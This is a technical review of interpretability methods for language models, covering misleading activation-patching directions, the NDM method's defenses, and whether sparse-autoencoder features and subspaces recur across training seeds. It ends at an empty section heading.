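Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first, x, is 1 on some inputs and −1 on others, but it has no effect on anything later in the network. The second, y, is 0 on every input, but changing it would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call x causally disconnected and y dormant.

Now take a clean activation (1, 0) and a corrupted activation (−1, 0):

- Patching x alone gives (−1, 0). The output stays the same because nothing reads x.
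- Patching y alone gives (1, 0), because y is 0 in both activations.
- Patching along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) gives (0, −1). The clean activation has a coordinate of 0.71 along the diagonal and the corrupted one has −0.71, so the patch subtracts 1.41 times the diagonal, or (1, 1).

The third patch changes the output because it gives y a value that never occurs on normal inputs. The diagonal coordinate also tracks x perfectly. A researcher who looked only at the diagonal might conclude that the network stores x there and uses it.

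Patching along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), gives (0, 1), which shifts y by the same amount in the opposite direction. The two effects cancel, so patching the whole activation leaves y unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues expect this situation in many MLPs, the feed-forward networks inside each transformer layer. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and maps them linearly to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space are disconnected. If the residual stream carries a feature past an MLP, the hidden values will usually correlate with that feature, including in the disconnected dimensions. Other hidden directions could affect the feature but normally don't. Combining one of these with a disconnected direction that correlates with the feature gives a misleading diagonal.

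### The experiments in language models

Makelov and colleagues searched the indirect-object circuit for information about which name comes first. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output in a chosen way. They trained one direction in the hidden values of the layer 8 MLP, which contributes little to the known circuit, and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

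The table shows the percentage by which each patch lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name's logit is higher.

| Patched part | Drop in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
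| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction had a substantial effect, although patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect. The residual direction kept most of its effect in the same kind of test. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

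The problem was slightly stronger with 100-dimensional subspaces of the MLP than with single directions. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even larger effect, so such directions don't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They found the same pattern in the larger GPT-2 XL, where patching one MLP direction could make the model output Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

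"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" recommends searching for subspaces in the residual stream and identifying which components write to and read from a subspace, instead of relying on the final output alone. Its experiments include two more checks, patching the whole component and removing any part of the subspace that later components can't read.

### Whether these cases are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and regard the cases as "simply discoveries about distributed representations". They see no reason to reject a subspace for including dimensions that later components ignore, because activations naturally vary in such dimensions.

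Wu and colleagues argue that the test can even reject a correct direction. Their example is the original paper's toy network, which computes h = (x, 0, x) from an input x and then outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The input reaches the output through h₃, while h₁ is disconnected and h₂ is dormant. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along the diagonal of h₁ and h₂ gives h = (3, 2, 1), which also outputs 5. Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the h₃ direction, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raised the output only to 1.8, an 80% smaller effect than patching along h₃.

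However, this result depends on the vector's length. A subspace patch uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. The misleading diagonal also passes the corrected test, because removing its disconnected part leaves a vector in the same direction. The test can't separate good candidates from bad ones in this network because the output depends on only one direction of h. It is more useful for GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

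Wu and colleagues' practical objections are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only about 4% of predictions, compared with about 70% for the residual direction, and they consider this a failure to find anything. They also point out that the GPT-2 XL experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so each direction may work only for its pair. Makelov and colleagues answer the first objection that several components in a circuit often contribute to one signal. Three components with an effect of this size would change the prediction.

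Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) and the researchers who replied to them mostly agree on what the patches do, but disagree about how to describe it. Either the MLP takes no part in the task, or it contains two subspaces that carry the information and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think the first is more likely, because the second would require nearly exact cancellation in MLP after MLP, and because random weights give the same result. They admit that the true explanation is hard to define. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.

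A partition should describe how the network computes its normal outputs. By that standard, the diagonal is wrong, even if the network's response to it is real.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general way to recognize such cases. It proves that if you split an activation into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, the effects sum, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole activation. (This approximation ignores interactions and other nonlinear effects.) A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts shift the output in the opposite direction. In the diagonal example, the parts shift y by −1 and +1, so the whole has no effect.

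Patching a trained direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation. In a sentiment task with the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Ordinary DAS training keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

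By this standard, even the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has an inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. Its location may still be right, but the extra effect is not evidence of that.

### NDM's first defense: independence

Huang and Hahn first argue that NDM chooses subspaces for their independence, not their effect. The diagonal example supports this. Since y is always 0, both diagonal coordinates equal 0.71x, so each determines the other. If the two values of x are equally common, the diagonals have 1 bit of mutual information, while x and y have none. NDM's training loss is also lower for the correct axes. If x varies continuously and neighboring points are 1 apart, the loss is 1 for the original axes and 1.41 for the diagonals, with each diagonal contributing about 0.71.

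NDM also does not directly optimize for subspaces with inflated effects. Huang and Hahn used patching results to choose among 24 settings, but this selects for large effects much more weakly than training a direction on its effect does.

However, the subspaces NDM finds in real networks are not fully independent. Suppose the two diagonals ended up in separate 32-dimensional subspaces that were otherwise independent. Their mutual information would be 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, which is 0.011 after dividing by the combined dimension of 64. The merging threshold for GPT-2 Small was 0.04, so NDM would not merge them. Only training the rotation could correct the error, but x might have little influence on the distance between neighbors because many other things vary in each subspace.

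A small error in the rotation can be enough if the output is very sensitive to y. If the recovered axis is tilted by 6 degrees from x toward y, patching it shifts y by sin 12° ≈ 0.21, about a fifth of the shift from patching along the diagonal. The first defense makes large errors of this kind unlikely but doesn't rule out small ones.

### NDM's second defense: the residual stream

The second argument is that NDM patches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Everything earlier layers wrote at a token passes through this point, so no information from earlier components can bypass the patch. Makelov and colleagues also checked that no direction in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 is disconnected from every later component.

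But a particular task may use only a few of those components. The three name mover heads read only 192 of the 768 dimensions, so a patch could combine a direction they don't read with a dormant direction they do. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS had more effect than whole-state patching at most of the residual stream locations they tested, including some where whole-state patching had no significant effect. Most of the extra effect came from changes in attention.

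This defense would therefore be weak for a method that trained its subspaces to have large effects, but it is more convincing for NDM, which doesn't train them that way.

Comparing the subspace patch with a patch of the whole activation would test both defenses directly. Huang and Hahn made this comparison in their test of memorized facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model took every answer from the prompt whether they patched all 1,536 dimensions or only one 256-dimensional subspace. But because both patches scored 100%, the percentages could hide a difference in the strength of their effects. Logit differences would be more informative.

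### NDM's third defense: inspection

Huang and Hahn also read the texts whose activations are similar within each subspace. This helps check whether a subspace holds the same information in ordinary text as in the test prompts, but it would not detect a misleading diagonal. On normal inputs, the diagonal coordinate is 0.71 or −0.71 depending on x, so texts with similar activations would clearly share the same value of x. The coordinate is easy to interpret because it includes x, but its effect comes from y. Inspecting which components write to and read from the subspace would be a better test.

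### Activations outside the normal range

The diagonal patch is misleading because it produces an activation that never normally occurs in the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their normal distribution. The change can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, or "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway.

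Huang and Hahn expect few such activations from NDM, because nearly independent subspaces can be recombined more or less freely. A natural test is to measure how far each patched activation lies from normal ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this and labels a distant activation pernicious if the patch also has a large effect, although a correct patch should have a large effect too.

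*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested distance measures against a known answer by planting hidden pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she". Each pathway fires only when activity in a later layer exceeds anything seen on the test prompts, so it never affects normal behavior. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to determine which successful interventions depended on them.

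Distance from normal activations was a poor way to tell successes through a planted pathway from genuine ones. Liu and Chen scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a planted-pathway success above a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Distance to the nearest normal activation scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task, which means the planted-pathway successes were usually closer to normal activations than the genuine ones. Its highest score on any task was 0.62.

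A test further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has on normal inputs with the same output. If the intervention changed the decision through a hidden pathway, much of its effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 or higher when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions helped in some cases, but none was reliable in all of them.

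DAS was especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the easily detectable kinds of planted pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended on those pathways. Even when they kept DAS away from the genuine subspace, it often succeeded, mostly through planted pathways.

Unmodified models gave more reassuring results. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, when DAS had to avoid the genuine subspace, about 30% of the successful "is" or "are" interventions relied on such neurons at the last token. The low rates suggest that hidden pathways rarely explain ordinary patching results in the smaller models, but the test would miss pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range.

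### Correct subspaces that show no effect

Patching can also fail on a correct subspace. A later layer can restore the original information, a problem Huang and Hahn avoided through their choice of layers. Networks can also have backup components that become active only when another component fails, such as the backup name movers in GPT-2.

Copies of a feature also hide the effect of patching only one of them, but patching in the opposite direction can reveal them. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two subspaces contains a 1, and both contain 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching a 0 into one subspace of the clean run leaves the output at 1, but patching a 1 into one subspace of the corrupted run changes the output to 1.

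The original information may also remain at other tokens. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, two movie reviews differed in an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching all tokens. A small effect at one token therefore doesn't show that the subspace is wrong.

An intervention can fail because of a sign error. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched SAE latents to planted features by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, so a latent pointing in the opposite direction counted as a good match. In one check, strengthening such a latent made the output negative, a ReLU set it to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0. Patching avoids this error because it copies values from a real input.

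### Geometric match and causal effect

Planted models let us check whether a direction that matches the known answer also has the right effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* did this with SAEs trained on a toy superposition network. A latent can point in the right direction but never fire when its feature is present. In that case, geometric recovery is weak evidence that the latent can be used to control the feature.

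*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found a stronger conflict between reconstruction and intervention accuracy in a network that tracks the hidden state of a random process. The correct probabilities of the hidden states are known, so the study could compare each intervention's effect with the effect it should have had. An ordinary least-squares regression reconstructed these probabilities best, but intervening along its directions had almost no effect. Interventions based on a regression with a penalty on large weights, chosen to make the interventions accurate, had mostly the right effects, but that regression's reconstruction error was more than ten times larger.

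A likely reason is that the best directions for reading a variable are not always the ones the network writes it along. An unpenalized regression can use faint variations that help with prediction but hardly affect later layers. This is a reason not to use a regression's directions as the ground truth for a subspace, even if the regression fits very well.

These studies tested single latents and supervised regressions, not NDM. Huang and Hahn's toy networks would allow the same comparison for a partition. Patching one recovered subspace should change the reconstructed features of one planted group and leave the others unchanged.

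### Which controls make a patch informative

The most useful comparison is between patches of the individual subspaces and a patch of the whole activation at the same layer and token. This comparison helps distinguish several explanations. The table shows the simplest patterns for two subspaces, A and B, that make up the whole activation.

| Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of both | Likely explanation |
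|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | A holds the variable |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | The effects cancel, as on the diagonals |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Each holds a copy, or the effect requires changing both |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The network doesn't use the information here, or restores it later |

Random subspaces of the same size are another important control. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examined small subspaces from which a regression could read the distance between brackets. Removing them hardly affected the network's accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it substantially, so the network did not seem to rely on the distance. Huang and Hahn's random rotations serve the same purpose for NDM.

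*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing whether an effect carries over to new kinds of prompt, and combining patching with experiments that remove the information. If a subspace passes these tests, keeping later neurons within their normal range can reveal some of the remaining hidden pathways, but not all.

This check would take little extra work on NDM's existing GPT-2 results. In the starting-year test, the effects of the 13 subspaces add up to 45.0 percentage points. If patching the whole residual stream at that token has a much larger effect, several subspaces may hold copies of the year or work only in combination. A much smaller effect would suggest cancellation. It would be best to repeat the measurement in log odds, because probabilities can't fall below zero, so effects on them may not add up even when the partition is correct.

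## Agreement between runs with different random seeds

Researchers train the same method on the same activations several times, changing only the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting weights), and check whether the results match. This check covers every subspace in a partition and needs no prompts, while interventions can test only a few of the subspaces because they need prompts that change one known variable.

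### What agreement can show

The case for treating agreement as evidence starts from a simple argument:

1. The activations have one correct division into subspaces.
2. The method finds that division whatever the seed.
3. Therefore, all runs agree.

If two runs disagree, either several divisions into subspaces fit the activations equally well, or training sometimes misses the correct one, or both. But agreement doesn't show that there is one best division and that training finds it, because a method can make the same mistake in every run.

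Principal component analysis involves no random choices, so it gives the same result on every run. The network's original axes never change either, but both did much worse than NDM on the GPT-2 intervention suite.

Runs can agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a four-dimensional space holds two independent feature groups, each in its own plane. Group A has variances of 4 and 1 along its two axes, and group B has variances of 3 and 2. Principal component analysis sorts the axes by variance, so cutting the sorted list in half puts the axes with variances 4 and 3 in one plane and those with variances 2 and 1 in the other. Each recovered plane contains one axis from each group. Every run returns these same planes, but their overlap with either true plane is 0.5, the chance level for planes in four dimensions.

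Agreement between runs is more informative when the runs could easily have produced different results. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start from random weights and can reconstruct activations about equally well in many ways, so agreement between two SAE runs means more than agreement between two runs of principal component analysis.

What the seed changes also matters. In three of the SAE studies below, every run used the same text in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. Their results therefore don't show whether the latents depend on the choice of text. NDM's intervention scores did depend on it.

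### Matching latents and subspaces

SAE latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers usually compare the latents' directions and count two latents as the same feature if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7 (an angle of at most 46 degrees). Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so they almost never match by chance, whereas about a quarter of random pairs in a plane would.

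The simplest rule matches each latent to the most similar one in the other run. Several latents can then share a partner. One-to-one matching prevents this by choosing the pairing with the highest total similarity, usually with a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm. If each run has n latents, with directions aᵢ in one run and bⱼ in the other, the average similarity is

agreement = (1/n) × max over pairings of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|.

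Suppose one run has latents at 0 and 20 degrees in a plane, and the other has latents at 10 and 90 degrees. Under the first rule, both latents of the first run match the one at 10 degrees, with a similarity of 0.98. One-to-one matching pairs the latent at 20 degrees with the one at 90, where the similarity is only 0.34, so the average agreement is 0.66 and only half the latents pass the threshold. In practice, the two rules give nearly the same matches for large SAEs.

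With many runs, researchers can choose one as the anchor and calculate a reappearance probability for each of its latents. This is the share of the other runs that contain a match. A latent that matches in 57 of 95 other runs has a probability of 0.6.

These measures compare directions, and subspaces need a score that doesn't depend on their axes. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), which concerns models of brain activity, uses a formula that also works when the dimensions differ:

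O = 2 × (sum of squared cosines of the principal angles) / (L + L′),

where L and L′ are the dimensions of the two subspaces. This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with one run in the place of the truth. If a 64-dimensional subspace from one run lies entirely inside a 128-dimensional one from another, O = 2 × 64/192 = 0.67, so the score detects that one run has merged what the other kept apart.

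### How many latents recur

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with about 131,000 latents on one of the feed-forward networks inside Llama 3 8B, a language model. They found that only 30% of the latents were shared, much less than many researchers had expected. They used a strict definition, counting a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

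In the much smaller Pythia-160M, 42% of 32,768 latents were shared between two runs. With nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents still appeared in no other run. This unshared fraction fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and the best-fitting curve leveled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique even with many more runs.

Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One fired on definite articles and similar words in legal and formal text, and its description predicted where it fired with a score of 0.91 out of 1. The closest latent in the other run had an alignment of only 0.27 with it and fired on punctuation and short connecting words. A researcher who saw only the first run would have no reason to doubt this latent. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

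They also found that ordinary SAEs, which use a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, were more stable than TopK SAEs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Their TopK SAEs reached an average agreement of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M. Ordinary SAEs scored lower and had many rarely active latents with poor matches. But they tuned each type of SAE for the highest agreement and averaged similarities instead of counting latents above a threshold. The two studies also used different layers and amounts of training, so it isn't clear which difference explains the reversal. For now, agreement isn't a dependable way to rank SAE designs.

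### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied which latents recur and why. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 after layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, 64 active per token. A latent counts as stable if its reappearance probability is at least 95% (a match in at least 91 of the 95 other runs) and unstable if the probability is at most 5% (a match in at most four).

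Most latents recurred often, with an average probability of about 0.75. Many recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable, although another table in the paper gives 45% and 8% for what appears to be the same setting.

Unstable latents mostly responded to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable latents more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds 88% of the time using only the descriptions.

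Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much each set contributes by setting some of its latents to zero and rebuilding the activations from the rest. Unstable latents fire on about 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents lowered explained variance only slightly and barely worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage.

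The unstable latents may still be real features, because a real but rare feature would also contribute little to the average reconstruction. In another experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues built a new SAE from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But some of its latents moved during training toward directions that recur less often, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

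Longer training helped only up to a point. As the training data grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then leveled off near 8%. The number of active latents and the type of SAE also affected it:

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
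| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |

The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose would have predicted, but it had the worst reconstruction. Someone choosing by agreement alone would pick it, while someone choosing by explained variance alone would pick the TopK SAE with 80 active latents, and neither measure shows which is closer to GPT-2's true features.

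Gerasimov and colleagues showed in a control experiment that SAEs trained with different seeds don't agree automatically. They trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable latents fell so far that most were unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds. Automatically generated descriptions of these latents could still score highly, so comparing seeds revealed a problem that interpretability scores did not.

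Low agreement on the random network may not mean that its activations have no features. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and even a random network gives each one its own direction. An SAE with 16,384 latents can't represent them all, so different runs might learn different ones. The control is also specific to SAEs. Principal component analysis would give the same result on every run, even on the random network, so other methods need their own version of this test.

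### Unstable latents in a shared region

Gerasimov and colleagues' central claim is that unstable latents differ from run to run but span the same region of activation space. If so, a method that looks for subspaces could give consistent results across runs even when single latents do not.

They first measured the effective rank of each set of latents, which is roughly the number of dimensions that the latents' directions fill. The unstable sets filled 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. Equal-sized samples of stable latents filled about 80%, or 620. They then took the subspace spanned by the strongest directions of one run's unstable latents. It contained nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as a subspace calculated from that second run itself.

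Much of this overlap could be chance. A random subspace of 450 dimensions captures 450/768 = 59% of any other set of directions on average, and one of 500 dimensions captures 65%. If the subspace from one run captured 90% of another run's unstable latents using 450 dimensions, the overlap would be only 0.76 on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. A random subspace of 50 dimensions captures 7%, so a high overlap with 50 dimensions would be much more convincing. Gerasimov and colleagues compare the real SAEs with each other but not with random subspaces.

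A stricter control would use the stable latents. Activations vary more in some directions than others, and all latents may tend to point in the high-variance directions. If one run's stable latents predicted the region of another run's unstable latents as well as the first run's unstable latents did, the region would have little to do with instability.

Some of their other evidence is harder to explain by chance. They trained a linear classifier to recognize unstable latents from their directions in one run, then applied it to another run. It did almost as well there, with an F1 score of about 0.7, compared with roughly 0.2 for calling every latent unstable. The unstable latents therefore lie in a recognizable part of the space. But a linear classifier can succeed if unstable latents tend to differ from the rest along just one direction, so this result doesn't show that they share a low-dimensional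 subspace.

### A synthetic dictionary with a shared plane

To show that such a pattern can arise from known features, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. They gave 80 of them ordinary directions and put the other 20 in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight randomly chosen features, all with strength 1.

TopK SAEs found the 80 ordinary features in nearly every run. The features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, and the latents matched to them were often far from the planted directions. But the subspaces spanned by these latents were clearly more similar across runs than random subspaces are.

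Runs with different seeds can learn different directions in the same plane and still reconstruct the activations, because many sets of axes can describe a plane. When two features in the plane are active, the activation contains only their sum, a single point in the plane. Latents at 0 and 90 degrees can produce that point, and so can latents at 30 and 120 degrees if their strengths may be negative. If strengths must be positive, a few more latents are enough.

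However, this can't be the whole explanation for the low reappearance probability. Any direction in a plane is within 45 degrees of one of four evenly spaced latents, and the cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, just above the threshold. If every run had learned even four well-spread latents in the plane, almost all of these latents would have matched one from another run. So either the runs learned very few latents for the plane, or many of those latents pointed partly out of it.

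In a region of 450 dimensions, two random directions would almost never be similar enough to match. A free choice of axes could therefore explain the unstable latents in GPT-2 better than it explains those in the synthetic data. But a region that large excludes only two fifths of the space, so finding it again in another run is weak evidence of which subspaces the network uses. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

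A further test suggests that the activations contained enough information to identify the features in the plane, but that SAE training didn't find them. The test used only activations for which a single unstable latent fired, and added the SAE's reconstruction error back to that latent's contribution. If the SAE has the other features right, the result is the planted feature itself. Clustering these corrected vectors gave directions much closer to the planted ones. The test isn't practical for real networks, because it requires knowing how many features are in the plane.

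*Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares clusters of latents across runs. It groups latents learned from CLIP, a vision model, by direction and checks whether the clusters' sizes and centers recur. Clustering also involves random choices, so the study repeats it on a single set of latents for reference. Its method, ConSDL, produced more consistent clusters than the alternatives, especially when there were many small clusters. This is closer to comparing subspaces, but a cluster's center is a single direction, so two clusters can have the same center and span different subspaces.

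### Whether agreement tracks true recovery

When researchers plant the features themselves, they can check whether runs that agree more are also more accurate. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) proposed using one-to-one agreement between runs as a stand-in for one-to-one agreement with the true features. Their first test planted 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of latents, 16, and the TopK version also had the correct number active, three.

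During training, agreement between five runs tracked true recovery and ended at a similar value. TopK SAEs reached a recovery of 0.97, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.63. In eight dimensions, the best one-to-one matching between two sets of 16 random directions scores about 0.6 by chance. The TopK result is therefore strong, but the ordinary SAEs may have recovered almost nothing.

The match between the two measures broke down when the number of latents was wrong:

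| Setting | Planted features | Latents | True recovery | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number of latents | 16 | 16 | 0.97 | Similar |
| Too many latents | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too few latents | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, each run learns several good versions of some features. One-to-one matching then has to pair the leftover latents with each other, so agreement understates recovery. Real SAEs probably have too few latents for everything a language model represents, and in the test of that case, agreement and recovery were both low.

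Agreement can also change while recovery stays about the same. In another test with 800 features and 80 latents, Song and colleagues divided the features into clusters and drew each activation's features from one cluster. As they increased the number of clusters from 1 to 100, agreement rose from 0.62 to 0.67, but recovery stayed near 0.74. That recovery is only slightly above chance, because in the test's 20-dimensional space the nearest of 800 random directions has a similarity of nearly 0.7 with any given latent.

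A theorem explains why agreement and recovery should coincide in the ideal case. If no two combinations of at most k latents produce the same activation, and two SAEs exactly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations, their latents must be the same apart from order and scale. For 16 latents with three active, the theorem requires 3 × 560² = 940,800 suitable activations, while the experiment used 50,000. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the SAEs could still succeed without meeting them.

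The first condition also excludes the features that subspace methods are designed to find. If three features lie in the same plane, the third direction is a combination of the first two, so a code that uses only the third feature can produce the same activation as one that uses the other two. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether two runs will agree. The synthetic dictionary with 20 features in a plane violates the condition for the same reason.

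The 2025 version of the paper says that TopK training directly optimizes for the theorem's conditions. The 2026 version more cautiously describes high agreement on real activations as empirical evidence of consistency, not a guarantee, and warns that consistent latents can still give misleading explanations.

Song and colleagues found that, on real activations, agreement depended strongly on how often a latent fires. The average similarity between matched pairs was 0.51 for latents that fired less than about 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most frequent latents. Rare features are therefore the hardest to confirm by agreement. They also hardly affect mutual information or explained variance, so those proxies have the same weakness.

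### Ten runs of a block-sparse featurizer

For methods that recover whole subspaces, the best evidence comes from Jerpelea and Ananthram, who trained ten BSFs that differed only in their seeds and checked how well a single block recovered each planted shape. A single block almost always recovered line segments, spheres, helices and tori well. Recovery of the other shapes varied between runs, with one block capturing a shape in some runs and two blocks splitting it in others.

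Jerpelea and Ananthram compared when the blocks of two runs fired and found that most blocks in one run clearly matched a single block in the other. The match was less clear for blocks whose shapes were prone to splitting, so a researcher without the planted answers could have used disagreement between runs to identify many of the doubtful blocks. The results were much the same when certain shapes tended to occur together.

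Every shape also ended up in exactly one block in at least one of the ten runs, so none was impossible to recover. Combining runs might give a better result than any single run, as it did for SAE latents, but this requires knowing which run recovered each shape correctly. Choosing the most common answer works only for shapes that the method usually recovers correctly.

Errors that recur in every run would be much harder to notice. With eight active blocks, for example, the BSF split every shape, and the first block may take the direction in which the shape varies most. If so, different runs could make the same split, and their blocks would agree even though each contained only part of a shape. Merging could cause the same problem if the same line segments shared a block in every run. Jerpelea and Ananthram did not test whether either kind of error recurs, and they compared when blocks fire,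 not which subspaces the blocks span. Measuring the overlap between subspaces from different runs would settle both questions with their existing data.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that statistics from a single run can often predict which latents will recur. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and calculated six simple statistics for each latent, such as how often and how strongly it fires. A classifier using these statistics ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone.

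Neighbor crowding, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE, was the best single predictor, at 82%. Crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a dense region seems to leave more freedom in placing latents.

One possible reason is that a latent in a crowded region has more nearby latents to match. For example, if 16 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, every direction in the plane is within about 11 degrees of one of them, which is a similarity of at least 0.98. Each latent would then count as stable wherever each run placed the 16, even though the correct unit is the whole circle. Stable latents can therefore be arbitrary pieces of a larger feature.

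Lim and colleagues tested whether matches are accidents of crowding by checking whether matched latents fire on the same tokens. The typical correlation was 0.90, and it was highest in the most crowded regions. A latent had almost no correlation with its second-best match. This is good evidence that most matches are not accidents of crowding. Dense circles of latents could still exist, but they don't seem to be typical of this SAE. Lim and colleagues also rotated one of the SAEs at random, which keeps its crowding but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted matches no better than guessing.

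The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models with little loss of accuracy. It worked somewhat less well on GPT-2 Small, and only after an adjustment for the different scale of that model's statistics. Estimating stability with the classifier takes less compute, but it doesn't add evidence that stable latents are correct. If a few statistics of a run largely determine which latents recur, agreement may partly reflect which latents are easy to learn in SAE training.

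Training choices can also change agreement a great deal. On the same Pythia-70M activations, 64% of latents were stable when 64 were active at a time, 56% when 128 were active and 3% when 256 were active. Many latents never fired in the 256 setting, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. The model's features can't have changed between these experiments, so the difference came from the SAEs.

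Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, raised agreement by adding a penalty on large weights. Among latents that were still in use, the share found in all three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting they examined most closely, the penalty also shut down all but 1,699 of the 16,384 latents. The number of shared latents therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

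They also tested whether adding a latent's direction to the model's activations changed the generated text in the expected way. This worked in 6% of attempts without the penalty and 13% with it, but the second figure leaves out the 115 of 300 sampled latents for which they could not get a valid description. Counting those latents as failures lowers it to 8%. The higher agreement may therefore have come mostly from discarding latents rather than from learning better ones.

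### A cross-seed test for NDM

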